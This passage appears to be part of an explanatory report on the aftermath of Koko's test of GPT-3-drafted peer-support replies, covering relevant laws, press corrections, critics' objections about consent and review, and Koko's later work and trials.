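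The Common Rule still depends on federal funding in 2026, so it would not require a company to get IRB approval to repeat the GPT-3 test with its own money. Newer state laws cover AI therapy, not experiments. Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, reports that Illinois and Nevada have banned products that claim to provide mental health treatment through AI, with fines of up to $10,000 in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada. Utah allows therapy chatbots but requires them to disclose clearly that they are not human.

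These laws would probably not have stopped Koko. The Illinois law exempts peer support, and Nevada's is aimed at AI that offers the kind of care a professional provides, which Koko told its users they would not get. However, a court could reasonably doubt that the Illinois exception covers a reply that GPT-3 wrote in full and a supporter sent without reading, because the exception is meant for help from people who can draw on their own experience.

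## How critics responded and what Koko did next

Morris's clarifications changed some of the press coverage in January 2023 but did little to settle the argument about ethics. Some critics had probably not heard his explanation when they spoke, but others had and still objected, mainly because they thought the label told recipients too little or that somebody outside Koko should have reviewed the test first.

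### Corrections in the press

New Scientist made the clearest correction. It first published its article on Tuesday 10 January, when it seemed that recipients had for a time been completely unaware of the chatbot. It later added Morris's statement about the label to the text, along with a note that he had clarified some details. Fast Company Middle East went further and told readers, "for what it's worth", that Koko's users knew the bot was helping.

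Other outlets changed less. Edwards corrected a sentence about the law but left a subheading saying that Koko had used GPT-3 on 4,000 people "without telling them first". InsideHook's *This Mental Health Service Used an AI Chatbot Without Telling Its Customers*, another article that drew on New Scientist, makes the same claim in its headline. NBC News' *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* quotes the full notice, "Someone replied to your post! (written in collaboration with Koko Bot)". It also reports that the benefits of the better writing vanished once people learned a machine was involved, the reading Morris had spent a week trying to correct.

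If the label existed, the phrase "without telling them" is wrong, but "without informed consent" is still accurate because recipients can't agree in advance through a notice on a finished reply. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* nearly makes this distinction when it describes the label and still concludes that recipients had not given "explicit knowledge or consent".

### Critics who may not have heard the explanation

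Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research center in New York, told New Scientist that the experiment raised "significant ethical and moral concerns" and deserved all the scrutiny it was getting. She most likely said this before the revision, so she may have been judging a test in which recipients did not know AI was involved. Her call for scrutiny is reasonable under either version, but she was not rejecting Morris's account.

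Caitlin Seeley, campaign director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, told Popular Science by email that people should know whether a human or a computer created what they are reading, and that the public should have more insight into how companies train AI programs. The article quotes Morris's first corrections but repeats New Scientist's earlier report that users had no up-front alert, so it is unclear which version Seeley had in mind. The label partly meets her first demand, since it mentions both a person and a bot, but it doesn't explain how companies train AI programs.

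Two academics who spoke to Vice objected to the test. Luke Stark, who teaches information and media studies at Western University in Ontario, criticized "the deception of potentially vulnerable people". Whether the test deceived people depends on whether the label told recipients enough, and Stark did not mention the label. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked who would be accountable if the AI suggested something harmful, and whether Koko was leaving all the responsibility to the users who chose the AI's drafts. Morris's explanation makes her question more pressing, because his defense relied on those users to catch bad drafts.

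The hostile tweets in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* date from 8 and 9 January, after Morris had begun to correct himself, but the people who wrote them may not have read his corrections. The thread got more than 8 million views, according to NBC News, and anyone who saw only its first few tweets would have had no reason to think there was another side to the story.

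### Critics who had heard it

John Grohol rejected Morris's explanation in a New England Psychologist commentary of 11 January. He quoted the tweet "Everyone knew about the feature" and replied that an objective researcher would have no way to back it up. He found the label cryptic because it didn't explain what the "collaboration" was or how a recipient could decline it. He also pointed out that Morris had not said how many drafts supporters had edited significantly, and that it was unclear whether Koko had measured harm.

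These are good objections, and Morris's statements don't answer them. Grohol's suggestion that researchers count on vulnerable people not to speak up is less convincing. As he admits, the public would probably never have heard of the test if Morris hadn't announced it.

About a week after the thread, two specialists in research ethics made narrower criticisms to NBC News. Leslie Wolf, a law professor at Georgia State University, worried about how little Koko had told recipients. She warned that careless or biased text could make people in mental pain feel worse if nobody reviewed it. Alex John London, who directs the Center for Ethics and Policy at Carnegie Mellon University, said that organizations should go through IRB review even when the law doesn't require it, because review reduces risk. He wanted to know how Koko had made sure that participants "were not the most vulnerable users in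 acute psychological crisis".

Morris replied that Koko always directs users at higher risk to crisis lines and other resources, and that it "closely monitored the responses when the feature was live". The referrals only partly answer London's criticism, since a person can get a crisis line's number and an AI-assisted reply on the same evening. The claim about monitoring goes beyond Morris's other descriptions of the test, in which Koko relied on the supporter to check each draft. With so many messages in a few days, though, the monitoring probably meant software, spot checks or a look at the ratings. Morris also told NBC News that he had no official data on the test to share, so outsiders cannot judge how well either safeguard worked.

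He confirmed, too, that recipients could not opt out except by ignoring a reply.

Wolf's and London's criticisms are stronger than most of what people wrote on Twitter, because they hold even if everything Morris said about the label is true. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz took a similar view in *Mental health startup criticized for AI use*, advising companies to think about what a reasonable consumer would expect, even where the law doesn't require consent.

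### How later accounts describe the test

The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and near-harms involving AI, lists the test as Incident 449, titled "Startup Misled Research Participants about GPT-3 Use in Mental Healthcare Support". The entry includes the revised New Scientist article and the Vice article, which both report Morris's statement that recipients saw a label.

The title is partly fair, since neither the label nor the disclaimer that Graber-Stiehl reported mentioned GPT-3. But "misled" suggests that Koko told people something false, when the label was true but incomplete. "Research participants" also assumes that the test was research, which Morris disputed with some justification. It would be more accurate to say that Koko failed to tell its users about GPT-3.

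Neville (2025) wrote in an August essay, *When Help Isn't Fully Human*, that Koko had GPT-3 "rewrite messages" to people seeking help and never got their informed consent. The criticism about consent is fair, but GPT-3 wrote first drafts for supporters and did not rewrite messages they had already composed. Neville's footnote also cites a paper on a different experiment, Koko's crisis-resource trial, which didn't involve GPT-3 drafts. Because that paper reports a randomized trial and has a university's name on it, a reader who followed the footnote could easily mistake it for the study that caused the outcry.

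### The promises of outside review

Koko had withdrawn the feature in 2022, after a few days of use and more than two months before the thread, so the withdrawal was not a concession to critics. "We pulled the feature anyway," Morris told Vice. In response to the backlash, he offered a change in how Koko would make such decisions in future.

Koko made its first offer in a blog post on 9 January. It thanked critics for their feedback but did not apologize, and announced that its clinical advisory board was meeting "to discuss guidelines for future work, specifically regarding IRB approval". Grohol took this as proof that Koko had not consulted the board before the test, and accused its members of being "asleep at the wheel". He may be right that Koko hadn't consulted them, but a meeting about future guidelines doesn't prove it. Koko wrote in the post that it works "hand-in-hand" with its clinical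 advisers, but did not say that they had approved the use of GPT-3.

The board was in any case a poor substitute for an IRB. Grohol lists Matthew Nock of Harvard and Jessica Schleider, then at Stony Brook, among Koko's advisers, and both had written papers with Morris. He also lists Fraser Kelton of OpenAI. These advisers can give useful advice, but they are not independent reviewers of a Koko experiment with an OpenAI model.

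Morris's second offer was better. On the Saturday after the NBC News article came out, he told the outlet by email that Koko was looking at ways to set up a third-party IRB process to review changes to its product. He wanted to go beyond the industry standard and show other nonprofits and services what was possible. External review would have addressed the main weakness in his defense, because outsiders would have reviewed a risky feature whether or not Koko called it research. It was also more than Facebook promised in 2014, after revealing that it had altered 689,000 people's news feeds to see whether emotions spread. Facebook apologized and overhauled its review process but kept it internal.

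As of December 2026, there is no public sign that Koko set up the third-party process or published guidelines after the board's meeting. The closest evidence is in an MIT alumni profile from June 2026, *Opening a door to mental-health help online*, where Shay (2026) writes that Koko's interventions have "the input of an external ethics advisory board". If this board is new, and not the old advisers under another name, it is more than Koko was known to have in 2022. But Shay doesn't identify the members or explain what they review. A company may ignore an advisory board's opinions, whereas an IRB can require changes to a study or refuse to let it begin.

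Koko seems unlikely to have arranged outside review without announcing it, because Morris wanted to set an example for other organizations, and they can't follow a process they don't know about.

### Koko's work since 2023

Since the controversy, Koko has mainly worked to find struggling young people on other companies' platforms and direct them to help. It was already doing this work before the backlash. Dobias and colleagues studied its self-help courses on Tumblr in 2022, when people could also reach the service through Telegram, Facebook Messenger and Kik.

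By June 2023 Morris was presenting this work to potential donors at an event for nonprofit technology startups. According to Good Good Good's *Meet the Nonprofit Helping Teens Find Mental Health Help On Social Media*, when a young person searches a social network for something like extreme weight loss tips, Koko's software detects the search, suppresses the dangerous content and sends a message that begins "Everything okay?" The user can then choose peer support, a self-help course, a crisis line or a personal safety plan. The article quotes Nock praising Koko for "figuring out what works best", but introduces him only as a Harvard professor. It mentions neither his ties to Koko nor the GPT-3 test.

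Koko has grown a good deal since then. According to an undated biography from Stanford Law School, it has reached over 4 million young people and worked with companies including Pinterest, TikTok, Tumblr, OpenAI and Twitch. More recently, Morris told Closegap, a service that schools use for daily check-ins with students, that Koko had reached over 6 million people in 199 countries. Closegap is adding Koko's courses on body image, self-harm and safety. The figures for Koko's reach don't show how many people finished a course or felt better for it.

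Koko has better evidence for its courses than it had for GPT-3's drafts. In October 2025, Morris told Kantor that Koko's entry in a large trial of ten-minute self-help programs had beaten all the others on 10 of 12 measures. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* (Kaveladze, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), which Morris co-wrote, reports that trial. The researchers chose 11 programs from 66 submissions and added an established one for comparison. They randomly assigned 7,505 American adults with symptoms of depression to one of the 12 programs or to a control lesson unrelated to mental health.

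Nearly all the programs helped immediately, according to the version published in 2026, *A crowdsourced megastudy of 12 digital single-session interventions for depression*. Four weeks later, only two had reduced depression significantly more than the control lesson, and neither result remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. One of the two, Interactive Cognitive Reappraisal, was probably Koko's, since Morris built Panoply around reappraisal. People who took it improved by 0.76 points more on a 27-point depression scale than the control group, which improved by about 3 points without any treatment from the trial. Koko's program may well have been the best of the twelve, but its lasting benefit was small at most.

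The trial was much better designed than the GPT-3 test, but its participants were adults from platforms that recruit people for studies. It is therefore little evidence of how Koko decides what to try on its own users, many of whom are teenagers.

### Morris on AI in 2025, and whether Koko has used it again

Morris told Kantor that he sees "both promise and risk" in AI for young people's mental health, and called it probably Koko's biggest area of interest. More and more young people go to chatbots for emotional support, and he doesn't want them to rely entirely on language models not designed for that purpose. Koko was starting partnerships with makers of language models and companion chatbots so that their struggling users can reach evidence-based services.

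This is fairly consistent with what he wrote in January 2023, when he thought GPT-3 could be useful but lacked something people need from each other. The arrangement reverses the GPT-3 test, in which Koko brought a language model into conversations between people. Koko also has a financial interest in the arrangement, because platforms pay fees that make up some of its income. Morris says he avoids partners whose business models concern him.

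There is no public evidence that Koko has used generative AI to write supporters' replies again. Stanford Law School's biography mentions "free AI-based digital interventions", but that could easily refer to the software that detects users at risk, which Koko had long before GPT-3. Shay describes the peer service in 2026 as young people "sharing brief, anonymous messages of support", much as they did before the test.

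Kantor also asked Morris whether he had tried anything that didn't work but taught him something. Morris talked about relying too heavily on a single platform and getting disappointing results in parts of India. The published interview, which Kantor edited and condensed, has nothing about GPT-3.

Dropping the feature may not keep AI out of such replies, on Koko or elsewhere. Neville interviewed volunteers at Crisis Text Line, an American text-message helpline, and found that some were asking ChatGPT on their own what to write. One pasted parts of real conversations into it. A Koko supporter could do the same today, and the recipient would see no label disclosing the AI's help.
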